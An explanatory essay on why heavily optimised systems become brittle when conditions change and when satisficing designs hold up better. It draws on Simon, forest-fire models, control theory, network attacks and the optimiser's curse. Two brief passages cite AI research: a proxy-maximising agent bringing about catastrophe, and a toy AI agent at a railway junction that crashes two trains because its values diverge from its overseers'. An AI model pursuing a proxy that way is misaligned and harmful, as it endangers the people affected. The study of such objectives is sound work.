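# Why optimised systems can break when conditions change, and when "good enough" designs hold up better

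## Optimising, satisficing and robustness

Optimising means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated objective, given a model of the world. Engineers optimise aircraft wings, retailers optimise stock levels, and AI companies optimise their systems against a numerical score. Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a set target, without looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, coined the word in the 1950s. People in engineering, ecology, finance and AI safety often claim that heavily optimised systems do very well in the conditions their designers planned for but break when those conditions change, and that "good enough" systems hold up better. Either claim could be true without the other.

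A traveller must arrive by 10:30 and can choose between two train itineraries. Each involves one change, at a different station, and trains on every line run hourly. The tight itinerary allows 5 minutes for the change and arrives at 10:00. The loose itinerary allows 25 minutes and arrives at 10:20. If the objective is the earliest arrival and the model is the printed timetable, an optimiser takes the tight itinerary.

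If the first train runs 10 minutes late, the traveller on the tight itinerary misses the connection, waits for the next train and arrives at 11:00. On the loose itinerary, the delay only shortens the wait on the platform, and the traveller still arrives at 10:20.

The 10:30 deadline is the target, the level of performance that counts as good enough. The minutes on the platform are a margin, which is spare capacity, time, stock or distance from a limit that goes unused in normal conditions. Robustness means keeping acceptable performance across a stated range of changes. Brittleness is a large, sudden loss of performance after a small or unplanned change. The tight itinerary is brittle because a 5-minute delay doesn't affect the arrival time, but a 6-minute delay makes it an hour later.

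The stated range matters because no system is robust to everything. The loose itinerary is robust to delays of up to 25 minutes on the first train, but if the second train loses 15 minutes instead, the tight itinerary arrives at 10:15 and the loose one at 10:35, which is too late. The *robustness* entry in the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary leaves out the range. It also contrasts robustness with optimisation, because a robust system usually has to run some of its parts below their best. That contrast is a reasonable rule of thumb, but including it in the definition assumes part of what the evidence has to establish. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that the complexity of highly evolved and engineered systems serves mainly to create robustness. If they are right, a design process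 can select for robustness as it can for speed or cost.

Margins take time, here 20 minutes on every ordinary day. Goerigk, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *The price of strict and light robustness in timetable information*, measured how much travel time robustness adds, using the German train schedule of 2011. Journey planners usually minimise travel time and the number of changes, but Goerigk and colleagues looked for routes that still bring passengers to their destination when trains run late. Strict robustness, the classic and most demanding standard, was too conservative. A weaker standard, light robustness, gave most passengers a modest guarantee with a reasonable increase in travel time.

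### Drift, sudden change and opponents

Distribution shift means any difference between the conditions a system was designed or trained for and those it meets in use. It covers situations that need quite different kinds of protection.

Conditions may change gradually. If the first train arrives one minute later each month, the tight connection lasts five months and the loose one lasts more than two years. A traveller who tracks arrival times can change plans in either case, and the larger margin mostly gives them more time to notice the delay growing.

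A loose itinerary can still fail after a sudden structural change. If the railway closes the line it depends on, the 25 minutes on the platform don't help, because there is no second train to wait for. The traveller would need another route.

An adversary chooses conditions to make the system fail. A rival who can hold up any one train by 11 minutes can make both itineraries fail. On the tight itinerary, the rival delays the first train. On the loose one, the rival delays the second train, which then arrives at 10:31. When delays come by chance, it matters how often they are likely to make a plan fail, but an opponent can choose where the delay falls, so the outcome depends on the plan's smallest margin. On the loose itinerary, that is the 10 minutes before the deadline.

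Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) discuss such strategic decisions separately in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, because assigning probabilities to another player's moves is often hard and sometimes impossible. A common answer is minimax, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. They object that a decision maker sometimes cannot specify the worst case.

### What Simon argued

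Economic theory in the early 1950s assumed that decision makers knew a lot about their options, had stable preferences and could work out which option ranked highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that this requires them to attach a payoff to every possible outcome and rank all the payoffs consistently. Maximising an expected value also requires a probability for each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform these computations, or that they could.

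In Herbert Simon's simplified model of choice, the decision maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an "aspiration level", then examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises when good options prove easy to find and falls when they prove scarce.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can make a search far shorter. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

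His other main example was the sale of a house, with offers arriving over a series of days. Simon derived the best acceptance price for each day, which is the price the seller can expect by waiting, provided every later acceptance price is also set optimally. In a simple case, one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price for the day before. With that acceptance price, the seller can expect $16,000 on average (a one-in-three chance of $18,000, and otherwise an average of $15,000), so $16,000 is the acceptance price one day earlier.

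The optimal policy is therefore itself a series of thresholds. These are hard to compute because the seller needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that information can start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

A second paper, in 1956, named the rule. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than sixty years of research, describes the 1956 paper's central example as an organism with very limited cognitive abilities that survives by a satisficing strategy well adapted to its surroundings. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins) quotes Simon's later explanation that the organism had several needs with no common measure, its environment was uncertain, and natural selection in any case predicts only that survivors will be fit enough. This is close to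 a claim about robustness, but it concerns survival in an environment that suits the rule, with little about what happens when that environment changes.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said the theory of satisficing was important because it showed how people could choose with reasonable amounts of calculation and very incomplete information. He thought a hard problem could be made manageable either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach was better in general.

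His example was a factory that holds buffer stock to smooth its production. If all costs are quadratic, the best rule is linear and easy to compute, and the only information it requires about future sales is their expected value. How widely sales might vary does not affect the rule. Although this rule is optimal for the assumed costs, it is at best satisfactory for the real ones.

Simon's 1955 paper hints that good-enough choices survive surprises, though he did not develop this into an argument. One of its decision rules accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. That rule rejects the tight itinerary if the listed outcomes include a 10-minute delay, but accepts both itineraries if the list holds only the timetable. In a footnote, Simon also reports giving friends and students a problem with an option that promised either very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody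 could compute. They resisted the choices on offer and tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the uncertain event.

That argument came later, and Schwartz and colleagues distinguish it from Simon's. They read Simon as saying that an ideal person with unlimited capacity should maximise, and that satisficing is advice for the rest of us. Their own claim rests on gaps in knowledge that no amount of computing would close. Better computers therefore weaken Simon's argument, and he expected recommendations to change as computers improved, but they do not affect the argument from missing knowledge.

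So the robustness claim needs its own support, and Artinger and colleagues offer some. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in a small sample, so a simpler model may predict new cases better even if it is slightly biased. They limit this point to uncertain or intractable problems. They conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when all the options, outcomes and probabilities are known.

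### Four things people call satisficing

In Simon's original sense, satisficing means searching until an option meets a threshold, then taking it. Suppose the traveller opens a journey planner that lists the earliest arrival first. That is the tight itinerary, and it arrives before 10:30, so the traveller books it and looks no further. An optimiser would choose the same itinerary, with the same 5 minutes to change trains. A satisficer who takes the first acceptable option may have no margin, because the threshold applies only to the planned result. A traveller who wants protection has to include it in the threshold, for example by refusing any connection under 15 minutes.

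A stopping rule can even be the optimal policy. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot and wants the best one. Artinger and colleagues give the solution, which is to reject the first 37 per cent and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them.

Other writers use "satisficing" to mean only meeting a performance target, with no search involved. Simon compared this to feasibility testing in linear programming, where a planner adds a minimum payoff to the constraints and accepts any plan that meets them all. Both itineraries pass that test, so the target alone is not enough to choose between them. A target can also serve as an optimiser's objective. Artinger and colleagues cite a model by Borch in which a decision maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy.

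Robust satisficing means choosing the option that meets the target under the widest range of departures from the model. When the risk is a delay to the first train, that option is the loose itinerary, which tolerates a delay of 25 minutes, compared with 5 for the tighter one. Schwartz and colleagues apply the idea to retirement saving. The saver looks for the strategy that yields a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, rather than the one with the highest expected return. They concede that this still maximises confidence in a good-enough outcome.

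Finally, limited optimisation means deliberately restricting how strongly an agent selects for a high score. This matters when the score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows theoretically that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, however, it can still improve on the present situation when given a suitable proxy.

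Evidence for one of these four practices does not apply to the others, since practices such as limiting an AI agent's capabilities and leaving more time to change trains have little in common.

### Three explanations of failure

When an optimised system fails, the cause may be the optimising, the objective or the model of the world. The traveller who trusted the timetable and arrived at 11:00 had the wrong model, because it left out delays.

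Suppose the traveller now has a correct model and knows that the first train runs 10 minutes late one day in five. The average arrival on the tight itinerary is then 10:12, still earlier than 10:20 on the loose one, so a traveller who minimises average arrival time keeps choosing the tight itinerary and misses the deadline one day in five. The objective is at fault, because the traveller needed to arrive by 10:30. An optimiser with the right objective and the right model takes the loose itinerary.

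*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more extreme example of a wrong objective. An AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Its values match those of the people in charge on three of the four switch settings.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
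| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises its own score crashes the trains every time, even though it perfectly predicts the result of each setting. An agent that picked at random among the settings that it scores at 0.7 or higher would crash them one time in three, so satisficing reduces the damage in this example but does not fix the fault.

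Optimising itself may contribute to failure in two ways. A given error in the objective or the model may do more harm the harder the designer optimises, because optimising favours the options whose value the error most overstates and removes every margin that the objective does not reward. Even a correct optimum can also include rare, heavy losses, which the designer accepted in exchange for a better average. Whether that counts as a design failure depends partly on what the designer owed the people who bear the losses.

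Some kinds of evidence separate these explanations better than others. In a mathematical model, a researcher can specify a correct objective and a correct model of the world, then vary only the strength of optimisation. This can show that optimising alone is enough to produce brittleness, but not that real systems work the same way. Proofs about decision rules and AI agents cover every case that meets their assumptions, so most of the dispute is about the assumptions. Experiments on AI systems let researchers change the score, the test conditions or the training pressure one at a time, so they are the most direct way to tell a wrong objective from a wrong model of the world.

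Tests that compare rules directly on data show which did better on new cases, but often not why, since a simple rule may win only because the optimised one relied on poor estimates. Real failures involve the highest stakes, and their causes are the hardest to separate. The record of these failures also has a gap that is hard to fill, because investigators write reports on optimised systems that collapsed but seldom on those that survived the same shock.

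## Mathematical models of how optimised designs become brittle

### A forest with firebreaks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, physicist Jean Carlson and control theorist John Doyle used a toy model of a forest to study what happens to a design optimised for a known hazard. A forester plants trees on a square grid, a spark lands somewhere, and the forester harvests the trees that survive the fire.

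Each square holds one tree or stays empty. The forester knows how likely the spark is to land on each square, for example from records of past fires. The spark does nothing if it lands on an empty square, but if it lands on a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

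Planting every square gives a yield of zero, because any spark burns the whole forest. Sparse random planting does better, because the trees stand in small, separate clumps and a fire burns only one of them. Near a critical density, the clumps join into one that stretches across the grid, and adding more trees then lowers the yield.

A designer who chooses which squares stay empty can plant well above that density. Carlson and Doyle began with an empty grid of 32 by 32 squares and added trees one at a time, each on the square that gave the highest expected yield. The trees ended up in compact blocks separated by lines of empty squares, which act as firebreaks, and the yield rose above 0.9.

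The firebreaks are concentrated where sparks are likely. An empty square means one fewer tree wherever it is, but a firebreak saves trees only if a spark lands near it. So the best layout has many small blocks of trees where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the blocks are all the same size.

Carlson and Doyle called this state "highly optimized tolerance". The forest holds far more trees than a random forest could and still tolerates the sparks its designer expected, but it is vulnerable to a different spark pattern and to mistakes in the firebreaks.

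In one model, a forest is optimised for sparks that cluster in one region, and then sparks fall evenly over the whole grid. Small fires were common under the original pattern, but under the new one, larger fires were more frequent in proportion to their size, because sparks now landed in the big blocks that the designer had left unprotected. A forest with randomly placed trees does not have this weakness, since no part of it differs systematically from any other.

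A single tree in a firebreak's line of empty squares lets fire cross into the next block, whereas one extra tree in a random forest hardly matters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, though, because a forest divided into equal blocks, without regard to where sparks are likely to land, also depends on unbroken firebreaks and would let fire through in the same way.

Carlson and Doyle add that a designer can protect the forest against gaps, or against several sparks at once, by giving up some yield. Engineers commonly make this trade by operating below peak performance. In the model, this means planting fewer trees than would maximise yield. In one such forest, many trees in the corner where sparks were most likely stood alone, in a checkerboard pattern.

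### Ninety per cent of sparks in one half

An optimised forest's loss when sparks fall in different places depends on how unequal its blocks are. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) replaced the grid with a continuous forest so they could solve exactly for the best size of the blocks, which they call patches.

Take a point where the spark probability per unit area is p and the surrounding patch has area s. The expected fire loss there is p × s. Smaller patches need more firebreak, and in two dimensions the cost of firebreaks per unit area is 2c/√s, where c is a constant that depends on how expensive they are. The total of the two is smallest when

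s = (c/p)^(2/3).

If the forester has a fixed budget for firebreaks, the formula keeps its form and the budget determines c.

Suppose that 90 per cent of sparks fall in the northern half of a forest and 10 per cent in the southern half. The south gets one-ninth as many sparks, so its patches should be 9^(2/3) = 4.33 times as large. If a northern patch has an area of 1 unit, the mean fire size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4.33 = 1.33 units. If 90 per cent of sparks later fall in the south instead, the mean rises to 3.99 units.

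A forester who ignores the spark pattern could use the same budget to make equal patches, each with an area of 1.82. The mean fire would then also be 1.82, whichever half the sparks favoured. Compared with the optimised design, this is 37 per cent larger in the expected conditions but less than half the size after a reversal. Equal patches give the lower average if the chance of a reversal is above about 18 per cent. Estimating that chance requires knowledge of the forest.

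An arsonist would ignore the averages and light the largest patch, burning 4.33 units of the optimised forest or 1.82 of the equal one.

A forester can also optimise for a possible reversal. If the chance of a reversal is one in five, the north receives 74 per cent of sparks on average and the south 26 per cent, and the formula makes the southern patches only twice as large as the northern ones.

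| Design, same firebreak budget | Mean fire, sparks as expected | Mean fire, sparks reversed | Fire set by an arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the 90/10 pattern | 1.33 | 3.99 | 4.33 |
| Optimised for a one-in-five chance of reversal | 1.46 | 2.53 | 2.66 |
| Equal patches | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

If the one-in-five estimate is right, the middle design averages 1.67, which is better than 1.82 for equal patches and 1.86 for the first design. So the large loss in the first row comes from a wrong model of the sparks, and a forester with a better model does best by optimising on it. But the more closely the patch sizes follow the forecast, the more forest burns when the forecast is wrong.

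Equal patches are also an optimum in this example, although they look like the unoptimised, good-enough choice. For a given firebreak budget, they make the largest patch as small as possible, so a forester who fears arson and wants to minimise the worst possible fire would choose this layout.

### Paying to avoid the largest fires

Newman and colleagues argue that a forest optimised for yield is at risk even when the sparks behave as forecast and every firebreak holds. Fire sizes in such a forest follow a power law, so very large fires are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Newman and colleagues compare the forester with a gambler who maximises total return and is certain to be ruined eventually, although a gambler who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin altogether.

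Their alternative still optimises, but it measures outcomes differently. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the forester values the outcome at (1 − s)^α/α. With α = 1, only the average loss matters. As α falls, large fires count for more, and below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. They call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the mean yield was 0.904 at the ordinary optimum, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Setting α to −5 raised the average loss, counting both burnt trees and squares kept empty, from 9.6 to 11.2 per cent of the grid. But the largest fires became much rarer, and losing the entire forest became impossible. Newman and colleagues warn that the drop in yield could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

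They also conjecture that the risk-averse forest would cope better with a changed spark pattern or a faulty firebreak, because its largest patches are smaller and so are the fires that result when two of them merge. They did not test this, but it holds under their formula for the two-halves forest, where any degree of risk aversion brings the ratio of patch sizes below 4.33 and so reduces the damage from a reversal. If every patch is a tiny share of the forest, however, the effect is slight, because no single fire is large enough for the forester to fear, and the forester remains badly exposed to a reversal.

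A forester therefore gets a safer forest here by optimising for something other than average yield. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) reached a similar result in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* by changing the period over which they judged a design. They let 1,000 small forests evolve. In each generation, every forest left two copies with occasional random changes, and only the best survived. They scored forests in one group, the "hares", on their yield after a single random spark per generation, and forests in the other, the "tortoises", on their average yield over every possible spark.

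The hares evolved faster and packed in more trees, because they had no firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fell. They usually crowded out the tortoises, but when a spark did land in that corner, it burned so much of each hare forest that the hares fell to 50 members, the number the model reserved space for. Judging a design on one spark overrates designs with no protection against rare sparks. This is a form of the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to do worse than estimated.

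Both groups lived under the same fixed spark probabilities, so the hares collapsed without any change in the environment. In another variant, forests that evolved under evenly spread sparks developed roughly equal blocks, which Zhou and colleagues describe as safe but suboptimal where sparks cluster.

### Comparing the forest with real fires

Carlson and Doyle (2002) went further in *Complexity and robustness*, claiming that in biology and engineering, complex structure is "inevitably intertwined" with a combination of robustness and fragility. Their forest model cannot establish that. In their first paper, they stressed that the model was not a realistic picture of any specific system and was at best remotely connected with forest management.

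Early support for the idea came from power laws, which appear in the sizes of power cuts, wildfires and many other events. How well the model matches real data depends on which version is used. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, fires at least four times as large should be one-eighth as frequent. In records of real forest fires, they are about half as frequent. In Carlson and Doyle's own earlier simulations, they were about one-quarter as frequent, and Newman and colleagues could not say for certain why this differed from their result.

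Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, later traced much of the disagreement to how plentiful firebreaks are. When firebreaks are dense, the steeper figure of one-eighth is right. When they are scarce, the models predict one-half, which agrees well with data on wildfires, power cuts and web file sizes. This restores the theory's fit to the data, but matching one slope is weaker evidence for a theory that can produce either. Random forests at the critical density also produce power laws, without a designer.

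Carlson and Doyle regarded the power laws as the least important feature of these systems. They proposed testing a system more directly by rearranging a few parts or slightly altering its surroundings. If its behaviour changes radically, the system is probably highly optimised. The test is good for finding fragility but not for explaining it, because a badly designed system might fail it too.

Another objection is that complex systems rarely have one designer to optimise the whole. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) raises this objection and replaces the single forester with many decision makers, each pursuing their own interests. The evolving forests of Zhou and colleagues partly answer it, since random changes and selection produced the same pattern of firebreaks without anyone planning it. But the researchers chose the score used for selection, so the model does not show whether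 real selection, in nature or in a market, favours anything so simple.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Control theory offers results about designs that engineers use in practice. A feedback controller uses measurements of a system, such as an aircraft's pitch or a reactor's temperature, to correct its behaviour. Linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG, is a standard method for finding the best controller. It assumes that the system responds in proportion to its inputs, that the penalty to be minimised grows with the square of the error and of the control effort, and that random disturbances follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the controller with the lowest average penalty is fairly easy to compute.

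It consists of a filter, which combines noisy measurements into a best estimate of the system's state, and a regulator, which multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers to get the correction.

Engineers already knew that the regulator on its own, working from exact measurements of the full state, keeps the system stable even if the real effect of each correction is half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. This allowance is called the gain margin. Many hoped that some similar guarantee would hold once the filter was added.

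In 1978 Doyle proved that none does. His proof was a single counterexample, a system with two state variables, one input and one output. It has two settings: q, the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal controller loses stability if corrections are stronger than modelled by more than a fraction 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

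If q and σ are both 5, then d and f are both 5, and the limit is 4 per cent. If q and σ are both 60, the limit is 1 per cent. Raising them further can make the limit as small as the designer likes, and it never exceeds 6.25 per cent, even when both are close to zero. In this example, penalising control effort less and assuming larger disturbances both made the design more sensitive, although engineers had often treated them as rough ways to make a design less sensitive.

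The controller is optimal for the model, but a 1 per cent error in one number in the model can be enough to make the controlled system unstable, even though nothing was wrong with the objective or the assumed noise. The stability margin can shrink without limit because the cost function does not penalise small margins.

Doyle's counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that most optimal controllers are fragile. He advised designers to check the margins of each design. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) identifies conditions under which an optimal controller tolerates modelling error. Suppose an engineer estimates a model from data and uses the controller that would be optimal if the estimate were exact. If the error is below a certain threshold, the real system stays stable and the loss of performance grows at most with the square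 of the error, so halving the error cuts that bound to a quarter. The threshold varies between systems and is tiny in Doyle's example, so the theorem is consistent with his counterexample.

Fragile systems are also harder to learn about. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on how much worse than the best controller a controller of this type must perform when any method designs it from recorded data. The limit is higher when the best controller is more sensitive to the unknown quantities, and lower when the data contain more information about them. When they applied it to variants of Doyle's counterexample and to other classic fragile systems, they found cases where any learning method, even a more cautious one, needs very large amounts of data.

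### What robust control changed

Doyle's counterexample prompted much research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins, as *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) recounts. In one method, based on a suggestion in Doyle's 1978 proof, the designer adds fictitious noise when computing the filter. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real disturbances, but the complete controller tolerates larger errors in the model.

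In the counterexample, suppose the designer assumes that disturbances enter only where the corrections do. With q and the assumed noise both at 1, corrections can be at most 1.08 times as strong as modelled. Raising the assumed noise to a million increases this limit to about 6 times. But the real disturbances have not changed, so the controller now performs worse than the optimum when the model is exactly right.

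Another approach, robust optimisation, was to include the model's possible errors in the problem. The engineer specifies a set of systems that the real one might be, such as every system whose response stays within 10 per cent of the model's, and looks for the controller whose worst performance across that set is best. As in the forest example, the safer design is the optimum of a different objective, and it protects only against the errors that the set covers.

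Lee and colleagues identify two kinds of system that remain fragile under any controller. One is ill-conditioned, meaning it responds strongly to some combinations of inputs and hardly at all to others. The other has unstable zeros, which make its state hard to infer from its output. The remedy for both is to change the system itself, for example by moving a sensor.

### Bode's integral

A result named after the American engineer Hendrik Bode constrains the sensitivity of every feedback controller, optimal or not. Sensitivity is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. At a sensitivity of 0.5, feedback halves the effect, and at 2, feedback doubles it. Sensitivity depends on the disturbance's frequency, because a controller that handles slow drift well may respond badly to fast vibration.

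If the system and its controller are both stable, and neither can respond at unlimited speed, the logarithm of sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies. Reducing disturbances at some frequencies therefore means amplifying them at others. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, like a broomstick balanced upright on a hand, the total is positive, and it is larger for systems that fall away from balance faster.

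In a published lecture to control engineers, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who must pile whatever comes out somewhere else. In theory, the designer could spread the pile thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein explains that this fails in practice because no one knows accurately how the hardware behaves above a certain frequency, so nearly all of the digging and piling has to take place below that frequency.

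Suppose a controller for a stable system halves disturbances over a quarter of the usable frequency range. If the resulting amplification is spread evenly over the other three-quarters, disturbances there grow by a factor of 1.26. Cutting disturbances to a tenth over the same quarter raises that factor to 2.15. A designer who aims only for an adequate reduction causes less amplification at other frequencies, and in that respect a modest target does protect the system.

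The broomstick is harder because the total is positive from the start. Stein puts the usable range of a human balancer at about 2 cycles per second. For a stick one metre long with its weight at the end, the best achievable sensitivity, held constant over that range, is about 2.2. For a 10-centimetre stick it is about 12, so a very small slip is enough to drop it. Aiming to keep the short stick only roughly upright, rather than perfectly still, doesn't help, because the same limit puts even that goal out of reach.

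A designer can also optimise for the lowest possible peak in sensitivity, so Bode's integral is not an argument against optimising. Stein criticises automated design tools, which reduce sensitivity at some frequencies as far as their settings permit and can increase it at frequencies where the model is unreliable. The designer may not find out until someone switches the system on.

### Random faults and targeted attacks on networks

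Random failures and deliberate attacks can affect networks very differently. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares random networks, in which most nodes have roughly the same number of links, with "scale-free" networks, in which most nodes have few links and a small number of hubs have a great many.

"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" (2000) compared a random network, in which most nodes have a similar number of links, with a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest. It measured how the average number of steps between the remaining nodes changed as others were removed. Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random hardly changed the average, because most of the nodes removed had few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, the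 order of removal made little difference. Maps of the Internet and the World Wide Web showed the scale-free pattern, and the finding became widely known as a hidden weakness of the Internet.

This resembles the arsonist in the two-halves forest, who targets the largest patch. But nobody had optimised the scale-free networks in the study. Their hubs came from a simple growth rule under which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The result shows that a network can be robust to accidents and fragile to attack, but not whether optimisation tends to produce such networks.

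Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the real Internet is not built like this. Many different networks can share the same list of link counts, and the important difference is where the hubs are. A router, the device that forwards Internet traffic, has limited total capacity, so it can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Network engineers therefore build the core from fast routers with relatively few links and put the routers with the most links at the edge, where they gather traffic from many slower users. Losing one of these edge routers cuts off its users but leaves the rest of the network working. A network with the same link counts but with its hubs in the middle would carry far less traffic, so an engineer would have no reason to build it.

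On this account, optimisation for traffic moved the hubs away from where their loss would do the most harm. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* describes a study that aimed for protection directly, by optimising a grid of wind power plants to lose less under uncertain wind and targeted attacks on its communication nodes.

The Internet has serious weaknesses of another kind. In their paper on the forest, Carlson and Doyle described computer networks as robust to the loss of a router or a line but extremely sensitive to software bugs. Alderson and Doyle later argued more generally that the automatic control systems that keep a complex network running through ordinary faults are also the main source of its worst fragilities, because they can do great damage if they fail or if an attacker takes them over. Albert, Jeong and Barabási could not have found that weakness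 with their model, which has nodes and links but no traffic, router capacity or software.

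## Mathematical results on the cost of accurate information

A forester with an accurate map of how likely sparks are in each place does best by optimising for it, but building the map takes years of fire records. Choosing the best option generally takes more information than choosing an adequate one. In some simple cases, mathematicians have worked out how much more it takes, and when no amount of data is enough to identify the best option.

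### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the company should still expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high.

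The chosen project has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project. The best project's estimate is correct on average, and no other project is worth more. Over many such decisions, the chosen project's estimate is therefore on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes put another project on top.

The gap between the best-looking project's estimated value and its true value can be large. Suppose every project is worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard error (the typical size of an error) of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average among 3 projects, 1.54 among 10, and 2.51 among 100.

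The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three projects with equally spaced true values.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. The curse fades more slowly than that figure suggests.

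A company can be disappointed by a project without losing anything by choosing it. If every project is worth 0, it makes no difference which one the company picks. But suppose it also has a project that it knows is worth 1, alongside ten speculative ones that are worth 0. About 82 per cent of the time, at least one of the ten will appear to be worth more than 1, and the company will pick a project worth 0 instead of the one worth 1.

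Satisficers also overestimate the value of what they choose. Someone who takes the first speculative project with an estimate above 1 gets a project whose estimate averages 1.53 but whose value is 0. Raising the target to 2 raises that average to 2.37. These averages do not depend on the number of projects, whereas the optimiser's average overestimate grows with it, reaching 3.24 with 1,000 projects.

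Smith and Winkler's remedy keeps the optimising and changes the estimates. Before comparing projects, the company moves each estimate towards the value it would have expected beforehand. If the true values of such projects average m, with a standard deviation of s, and an estimate v has a standard error of e, the adjusted value is

m + (v − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

Suppose past speculative projects were worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The multiplier is then 0.2, so an estimate of 1.54 shrinks to 0.31, and the company takes the project worth 1. If the mean and standard deviation are right and the values and errors follow bell curves, the highest adjusted estimate is correct on average, even though it was selected for being the highest. Smith and Winkler call this method "disciplined skepticism".

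The adjustment requires an accurate estimate of s, the spread of true values. A company that wrongly believed s to be 2 would use a multiplier of 0.8, value the same project at 1.23 and again make the wrong choice. One solution is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates s from the whole set of projects. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, both papers used this method. With only a few projects, however, the estimate of s is also rough.

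Researchers have since developed other corrections. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derived new confidence intervals for the policy that performs best in a randomised trial, because the usual ones are unreliable after selection. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods in simulations. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed widely, while cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, did best when they were similar. The best method therefore depends on how much the treatments differ, which is often what the experiment was meant to find out.

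### Finding the best and finding one that will do

Statisticians use the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, to study how many trials learning takes. A learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and sees a noisy payoff each time. To find an option whose average payoff is within ε of the best, with a fixed chance of error, the learner needs a number of trials proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of options. Doubling the number of options therefore doubles the trials, and halving ε quadruples them. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) cites a method that achieves this rate and a proof that no method can improve on it in general.

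A learner can check whether an option meets a known target without testing the others, which isn't possible when looking for the best option. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, consider a learner who needs just one option above a target, such as a drug candidate effective enough to develop further. The learner can stop testing once confident that one candidate qualifies. If 50 options in 1,000 are good enough, a learner who draws them at random will need about 20 draws on average to come across one.

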